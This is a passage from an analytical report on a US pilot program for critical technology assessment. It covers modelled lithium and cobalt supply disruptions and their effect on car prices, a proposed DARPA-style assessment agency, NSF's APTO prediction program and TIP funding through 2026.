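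A small survey can reveal misunderstandings that experts had not thought of. Respondents wanted the government to put life-saving drugs first, which sounds like the official definition of essential medicines. But one respondent counted a prescription acid reflux drug as life-saving because they could not eat without it, while the official list focuses on emergencies such as pandemics and chemical attacks. A policy could therefore do what its designers promised and still leave many people feeling deceived. Respondents also worried about higher prices and about manufacturers gaming the rules. A larger, representative survey would have to establish how common these views are.

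### If China restricted lithium

The battery team followed a single disruption from the mine to the car dealer. Elsa Olivetti's group at MIT modeled the minerals and Kate Whitefoot's group at Carnegie Mellon modeled the car market. They picked their scenarios after interviewing mining companies, battery makers and automakers. O'Connor, Bhuwalka and colleagues later described the whole model in *Battery Materials Supply-Chain Disruptions and U.S. Vehicle Prices*.

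In the main scenario, set in 2030, China cuts its exports of refined lithium by 30 percent. China refines more than half of the world's supply, so everyone else loses about 15 percent. Existing mines elsewhere can raise output by at most a tenth, and new ones take 10 to 15 years to open. Even with that extra output, the quantity sold is 8 percent below normal. The price of lithium rises from $20,000 to $80,000 a ton, and the cost of a battery from $99 to $126 per kilowatt-hour. A 100-kilowatt-hour battery, enough to drive a car about 300 miles, costs $2,700 more.

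Some buyers then turn to gasoline cars. Automakers plan production years ahead, and in the model they can build only 2 percent more of any vehicle, so gasoline cars rise in price too. The average new car, electric or not, costs $1,620 more, and the average SUV $2,120 more. New vehicle sales fall by 5.3 percent and electric vehicle sales by 14 percent. Workers on battery production lines lose 29,300 months of wages, equal to about 2,400 jobs for a year.

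The Network wrote that 500,000 to 900,000 households would be "unable to purchase a new vehicle". In the model, these households buy a used one instead.

Consumers would lose $24 billion a year in all. The Network also stated that every car buyer would be worse off by $348 and every SUV buyer by $720. These figures are much smaller than the price increases because they are averages that include people who buy used vehicles, about 44 million buyers in total, according to the market sizes that O'Connor and colleagues give. Divided among the 13.4 million who buy new, $24 billion is about $1,800 each. The true loss could be larger, because used cars would probably become more expensive too and the model leaves that out.

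A shortage changes automakers' profits by less than 2 percent, because they pass nearly all of the extra cost on to buyers. They therefore have little reason to spend money on preventing one.

The team estimated battery costs for six scenarios and simulated how three of them would affect the car market. Without any disruption, the estimated cost was $99 per kilowatt-hour.

| Scenario | Material price per ton | Highest price, 2010–23 | Battery cost per kWh | Rise in average new car price |
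|---|---|---|---|---|
| China restricts lithium | $20,000 to $80,000 | $80,000 | $126 | $1,620 |
| US lithium mines open late | $20,000 to $40,000 | $80,000 | $108 | $530 |
| Disasters close Congo's cobalt mines | $49,280 to $479,360 | $94,000 | $126 | $1,535 |
| US bars cobalt from informal mines | $49,280 to $199,360 | $94,000 | $110 | Not modeled |
| China restricts graphite | $10,000 to $20,000 | Not given | $109 | Not modeled |
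| Nickel ore declines (2040) | $20,000 to $88,457 | $32,000 | $138 | Not modeled |

The model's cobalt price looks far too high. It rises almost tenfold after a disruption milder than the Network's historical example from the early 1990s. In that case, mine collapses, floods and strikes cut the Congo's share of world production from over 60 percent to less than 10, and the price rose from $17 to a little over $40 a kilogram.

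The reason lies in how strongly buyers respond to price. The model uses the equation

m / m₀ = (r / r₀)^ε

where m is the quantity that buyers want, r is the price, m₀ and r₀ are their normal levels, and ε is the elasticity of demand. For lithium the team set ε at −0.066, so a 10 percent increase in price reduces demand by only about 0.6 percent. The price has to rise enormously before buyers give up the missing 8 percent. *Estimating price elasticity of demand for mineral commodities used in lithium-ion batteries*, a study from the US Geological Survey, puts the figure at −0.11 for lithium and −0.45 for cobalt, where the team used −0.07.

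If the Geological Survey's figures are put into the same equation, with the same quantities, the price of lithium roughly doubles, to $42,000 a ton, instead of quadrupling. That is close to the price when US mines open late, a scenario in which the average car costs only $530 more. Cobalt rises to about $70,000, well within its recent range. These results are not conclusive, because the two sets of estimates may cover different lengths of time, and buyers can adjust less in the first months of a shortage. Still, O'Connor and colleagues' robustness checks concentrate on the car market, and the mineral prices needed testing at least as much.

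The $24 billion loss also depends on how many electric cars are sold. The team assumed that electric models would make up 48 percent of new cars and 30 percent of new SUVs in 2030, or about 36 percent of the two together. Whitefoot, in *Future Battery Material Supply Issues Can Substantially Impact US Car Prices*, called this optimistic even in 2023. Consultants Sorensen, Campbell and Sedlacek (2025), in *Slower adoption, higher prices, and an altered domestic supply chain*, have since lowered their forecast of US demand through 2032 as incentives shrank and tariffs pushed up prices. At the sales the team assumed, more expensive batteries would add about $16 billion a year to the cost of building electric vehicles. With half as many sold, the extra cost would be about $8 billion and fewer people would be competing for gasoline cars, so the total loss would be smaller.

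The price of lithium before the restriction makes a similar difference. In the model, each $10,000 increase in the price of a ton of lithium adds about $4.50 per kilowatt-hour to the cost of the battery. If lithium started at $10,000 a ton and quadrupled, the battery would cost $13.50 more per kilowatt-hour, half the published increase. Lithium has sold for as little as $5,000 a ton since 2010.

A Chinese export control on graphite would be less of a danger than one on lithium because US manufacturers can use synthetic graphite at about twice the price. Sorensen and colleagues warned that proposed US tariffs, including one of 921 percent on graphite materials, could also raise battery costs enough to reverse two years of falling prices.

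Researchers can use a model to test remedies before a shortage happens. An extra 100,000 tons of recycled lithium, less than 4 percent of world supply, would reduce the rise in the average car price from $1,620 to $240. If automakers offered cobalt-free batteries in 68 of 107 electric car models instead of six, a cobalt shortage would add $490 to the average car price instead of $1,535, though cars with those batteries would go about 50 miles less on a charge. The extra lithium appears to help so much partly because of the low elasticity. When buyers hardly respond to price, even a small shortage raises prices sharply, so a small reserve can prevent most of the increase.

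O'Connor and colleagues did not estimate what either remedy would cost, and the experts who suggested the scenarios did not say how likely each one was. Deciding how much to spend on protection requires both estimates. If China had a one in 20 chance of restricting lithium in a given year, the expected loss for that year would be $1.2 billion. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $240 million.

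## The proposal for a permanent program and what government did

The Network's main recommendation was that the federal government create a permanent program, which could commission the cost and probability estimates that the battery study lacked. *Conclusions and Future Needs, Gaps, and Challenges* calls it a "rapid critical technology assessment entity" that would serve both Congress and the executive branch. It would supply analysis for the national technology strategy and for TIP's yearly review of key technologies, and work on problems that involve several departments.

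### A program modeled on DARPA

Each program manager would cover one area, such as AI or semiconductors, look for problems that officials face there, and pay researchers in universities, companies and government laboratories to study them. Most contracts would last between six months and two years. A government director would look for problems that cross departments, and a technical director would look for links between topics. They and the program's overall director would decide which areas to add, shrink or drop. The budget would not be earmarked for particular technologies. The Network's *A Vision for the Future* recommends spending 50 to 80 percent of it on outside contracts at first and 80 to 90 percent later.

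Agencies and members of Congress could share the cost of a study. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, for example, might jointly fund one about chips. The Network hoped this would keep the work relevant and give officials a stake in it. However, an agency will more readily pay for a study of its own mission than for one that might show its priorities harm another department's. The directors would have to keep enough money of their own for studies that no agency wants to fund.

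Most of this design, including the managers' freedom to choose problems, comes from DARPA. The Network cites Fuchs's 2010 paper on the agency when it compares the pilot to DARPA. During the pilot, Fuchs and a small staff did the program managers' job themselves. She introduced the two battery teams to each other, asked them to work together and then largely left them alone. She ran the generic drug teams in parallel instead, so that the findings on shortages and on public opinion would be independent.

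The Network wanted the program to take less risk than DARPA, so it ruled out high-risk analyses. DARPA can accept many failed projects because one success may make up for them all, whereas a mistaken analysis could send public money to the wrong place. The Network also ruled out building long-term databases, which it thought established agencies would do better. But it still wanted program managers to advance analytic methods, and new methods often mislead at first. The pilot's finding about disruptive Chinese papers came from such a method and looked much weaker after later research. A program that avoided all such work would miss important warnings, so it should instead publish early results and clearly label them as early, as the pilot's reviewers tried to do.

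Program managers would serve one to three years, compared with three to five at DARPA. Short terms would keep the staff up to date and make the job a step toward senior positions. But some contracts could last four years, longer than the term of the manager who commissioned them. The Network wrote that people with the right mix of technical, industrial and policy experience are rare, and a program with one-year terms would constantly have to find more of them. The Network proposed that foundations pay for fellowships to train them.

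The members also considered a club of experts who elect new members, like the Jasons, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The members, who were grant recipients themselves, decided against it, partly because the club's existing members would have reason to protect their own funding.

### Why not use existing advisers?

From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the social and economic effects of new technologies, nearly always at the request of its members. The office's reports had a good reputation, but too few members and committees supported it strongly enough to save it when Congress cut off its funding. The Network thought this was partly because the office, unlike the Government Accountability Office (GAO), did not focus on what taxpayers got for their money.

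The Network's *Current and Historical US Capabilities in Critical Technology Assessment* finds gaps in the remaining capabilities. GAO has published more than 30 technology assessments in over 20 years, often from an accountant's point of view. The National Academies can call on the country's leading experts, but their committees of 12 to 18 people typically take two to three years to agree on a report. Each agency has its own data and mission, and sharing between them is limited. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another technology policy group, similarly argued in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* that the United States almost missed the strategic importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government was responsible for spotting such technologies.

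The best argument against the proposed program is that Congress could instead expand GAO's existing office for science and technology assessment. The Network acknowledged that the office's studies deal more closely with the technical side of policy. GAO also has a sponsor in Congress and a secure place in government, while the proposed program would have neither. The Network admitted that the program would depend on agencies and congressional offices as "clients". The Office of Technology Assessment did not survive even with Congress as its sponsor, so a program with no direct sponsor looks even more fragile.

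Research centers such as RAND and MITRE, which work for the government under long-term contracts, could run faster studies than the National Academies' committees, so the slowness of those committees does not show that the country needs a new institution. RAND housed a Critical Technologies Institute for the government in the 1990s. The case for a new program is stronger where several departments each hold part of the data and none has a reason to pay for the whole analysis. GAO, which answers to Congress, would also be an awkward choice to help the White House write its strategy.

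### Did the pilot change any decisions?

Fuchs said the pilot had shown that critical technology assessment is feasible, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF-Funded Effort Seeking Data-Driven Approaches to Technology Assessment, Investment Concludes Pilot Year*. That claim is fair, since the teams produced five sets of studies in a year. She also made the much larger claim that such assessment "can ensure that the country makes smart investments".

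The Network wrote that its work had influenced outcomes at DARPA, the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy, and the White House, including its budget office. It did not name a decision that changed as a result, and its list did not include the AI study. In the most concrete case, the Commerce Department hired Hassan Khan, who led the semiconductor work, to put its recommendations into practice. The department evidently valued his expertise, but his hiring does not show that it changed its conditions for chip subsidies.

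The Network's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* points out that the ultimate results of a technology policy may take 10 to 30 years to appear. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. A permanent program could use a quicker test by asking officials what they plan to do before each study and checking afterward whether they did something else. This would identify studies that nobody used, though it would not prove that the new decisions were better.

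The pilot also tested a somewhat different organization from the one the Network recommended. Academics proposed the pilot's studies, whereas program managers in the recommended organization would start with the government's needs. According to the Network's launch slides, one goal of the pilot year was to demonstrate the potential advantages of a network over other kinds of organization. No other kind of organization attempted the same studies, so the pilot offers little evidence of those advantages.

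A more serious gap is in security, one of the Network's three missions. The Network's *Executive Summary* lists what each demonstration measured, and the lists mention scientific competitiveness, economic well-being and social well-being, but never security. The appendix on the four technologies has nine measures, including productivity, job postings and the cost of electric vehicles, but none for security, which gets at most a qualitative discussion. A companion table on research funding, scientific discovery and commercialization has no security measure either. The Network's *Cross-Cutting Lessons from the Five Pilot Areas* says that security risks from losing technological leadership "were not a focus" and that future assessments should include them.

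The main argument for the program is that it could weigh national goals against each other. In Fuchs's example of chip plants, an analyst cannot say how much extra to pay for the security of a domestic plant without estimating how much security it would provide. Experts could give rough estimates in interviews, for instance by judging how likely a supplier is to cut off exports and how long the military could cope. The pilot had people who knew how to conduct such interviews, but it used them to study experimental devices.

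The members doubted how far anyone could compare different technologies. Some thought that ranking chips against drugs or batteries meant comparing "apples to oranges", and that annual lists with supporting analysis might be easier to produce and to explain to politicians, although Fuchs had started out by criticizing lists. The pilot's methods are better suited to choices within one technology, such as whether to recycle more lithium or switch to cobalt-free batteries. Congress must still choose between technologies when it divides a fixed budget, and the Network did not offer a method for that.

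### Praise, and the problem of interests

Many of the sixteen people who praise the report in its opening pages had ties to the project. Adam Falk ran the Sloan Foundation, which had paid for the workshops, and Farnam Jahanian was president of Carnegie Mellon. Norman Augustine and John Hennessy had backed Fuchs's earlier attempt to get an analytic program into law. Rob Atkinson led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and Wendy Edelberg led the Hamilton Project. ITIF's *Securing Our Future* (2023) lists both groups as joining the Network in the launch. Gerald Epstein, a former White House science official, called the work "a successful proof of principle", and the evidence roughly supports that description.

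People who doubt that governments should choose technologies can find support in the report. The Network wrote that earlier lists of critical technologies were often "little more than reflections of stakeholder interests", and that the engineers who know a technology best often work for firms with a stake in it. The proposed program would recruit some of its managers from industry for terms of up to three years. Some would presumably hope to return, and a manager who plans to leave for a chip company may hesitate to recommend against chip subsidies.

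The usual answer is that the government already chooses technologies. The CHIPS and Science Act put tens of billions of dollars into one industry, and officials had to decide where the money went whether or not they had good analysis. This is a good argument for studying such choices more carefully but not for making more of them, and better analysis might sometimes show that the government should stay out.

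### NSF turns to prediction

NSF names one program, Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), as building on the pilot. NSF's *TIP Roadmap* (2024) lists the Network as a completed pilot that "directly informed" APTO. NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)* (2023) invited proposals on June 22, 2023, four months before the launch of the Network's final report, so the report cannot have prompted the program. But TIP could follow the Network's work in progress, so earlier discussions may have influenced APTO.

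APTO pays researchers to build models of what a technology will be able to do, how much of it companies will produce and how widely people will use it. The models should predict at least five years ahead, and ideally decades. They should also show how public or private investment would change these outcomes. In one example from NSF, a model gives the probability that the best telecommunications equipment in 2030 will reach a certain bandwidth.

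The Network's members were far more cautious, writing that critical technology assessment is not primarily about making predictions. In a short essay in the report, John Alic, Tom Mitchell and Granger Morgan explained that useful forecasts depend on stable patterns, which major inventions disrupt. Solar power cost less in 2019 than experts had expected it to cost in 2030. High-temperature superconductors still show no clear pattern after decades of research. They thought analysts could often identify a technology's general direction and the obstacles in its way, but that predicting the exact date of an advance should not be a priority.

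The two positions are not completely opposed, because APTO asks for probabilities and requires researchers to test them. They can build a model with data up to 1980, for example, and check what it predicts for 1985 and later. One of the scores that NSF suggests is log loss, which for a single event is

L = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a model gave 70 percent to the right outcome and a simple continuation of past trends gave it 40 percent. Their losses would be 0.36 and 0.92, and the lower score is better. If complicated models could not beat simple trends over many such tests, that would support the Network's caution.

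A good score would still not show what happens when the government spends more. Investors put money into technologies that already look promising, so a model could predict progress well from earlier spending even if extra spending achieves little. NSF recognized that early models might find only correlations. It suggested getting better data partly from experiments, such as randomly assigning 50 companies to different ways of increasing production.

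The hardest part of APTO's aim is to learn, before anyone has made a technology work, how decisions could affect its production and use. Such a technology has no established pattern, and Alic and his coauthors expected forecasts to be least reliable when there is none. Researchers can only borrow patterns from other technologies and hope they apply.

NSF later announced APTO's first awards, worth up to $51.4 million over five years. They went to Northwestern University, the University of Chicago and three companies: Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom and Macrocosm. Both universities had belonged to the Network, but Carnegie Mellon was not among the recipients. Work had begun by September 2025, when a researcher joined a project that the web page *APTO* (2025) describes as building measures and predictive models of technological change.

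APTO's budget is about $10 million a year, more than twice the pilot's. It funds long-term research to meet TIP's own need for assessment, whereas the Network had asked for an organization that could answer a question from a congressional committee or a department within months.

### The roadmap and the money

TIP made its most important choice of technologies with a different adviser. The roadmap, which NSF's *About the "CHIPS and Science Act"* dates to August 12, 2024, kept all ten technology areas from the Act but concentrated new investment for the next three years on four: AI, biotechnology, advanced communications, and data storage and cybersecurity. NSF said it could not afford to make significant progress in all ten at once. Barfield (2024) also noted this reason in *The National Science Foundation*.

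MITRE did the analysis under an existing contract. It drew on more than 200 public comments, policy documents and outside studies, and considered nine kinds of risk over five years, including weak supply chains, shortages of skilled workers and threats to national security. The Network had not measured national security. TIP also considered what other agencies were already spending on chips and clean energy, and its final four choices included neither semiconductors nor batteries. NSF plans to repeat the assessment every three years, although the Network had expected to support a yearly one.

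TIP's choice weakens the claim that existing bodies cannot do this work, at least when an agency needs to set priorities for its own budget. It is weaker evidence on whether they can handle problems that span several departments, the main purpose of the Network's proposed program.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which must write the national technology strategy, is small for that task, with a budget of $8 million in fiscal 2026, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). In September 2026, Brian Stone, who was then performing the duties of NSF's director, told researchers in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that NSF's direction was consistent with *Science: A New Golden Age* and the White House's memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget. He also promised that NSF would get better at measuring and learning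 from how it supports science. This resembles part of what the Network wanted, though Stone was writing about NSF's own grants.

TIP has never received the $20 billion over five years, an average of $4 billion a year, that the Act authorized, since an authorization only permits later spending. ITIF's *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025) counted just $410 million in supplemental funds from the Act. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, wrote in *IMHO* (2026) that TIP's budget then grew from $618 million in fiscal 2024 to $901 million in 2026, but objected that the overall research account had not grown. NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million over the same two years, although TIP's increase accounted for only about a third of that. The social sciences lost 40 percent, which could also hurt technology assessment,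 since the Network relied heavily on economists and other social scientists.

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about TIP. Its 2026 budget request named the directorate as one of three priorities at NSF, alongside AI and quantum information science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) shows that the 2027 request would give TIP only $350 million. Michele Hujber reported this as a 43.4 percent cut, which matches a cut from the older budget of about $618 million. From the $901 million for 2026, the cut would be 61 percent.

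Congress has resisted cuts on that scale. The administration asked for about $4 billion for the whole of NSF, but the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion on May 13, 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That would still be 20 percent less than in 2026. Widder pointed out in September, in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), that NSF's authorities under the CHIPS and Science Act will also lapse unless Congress renews them.
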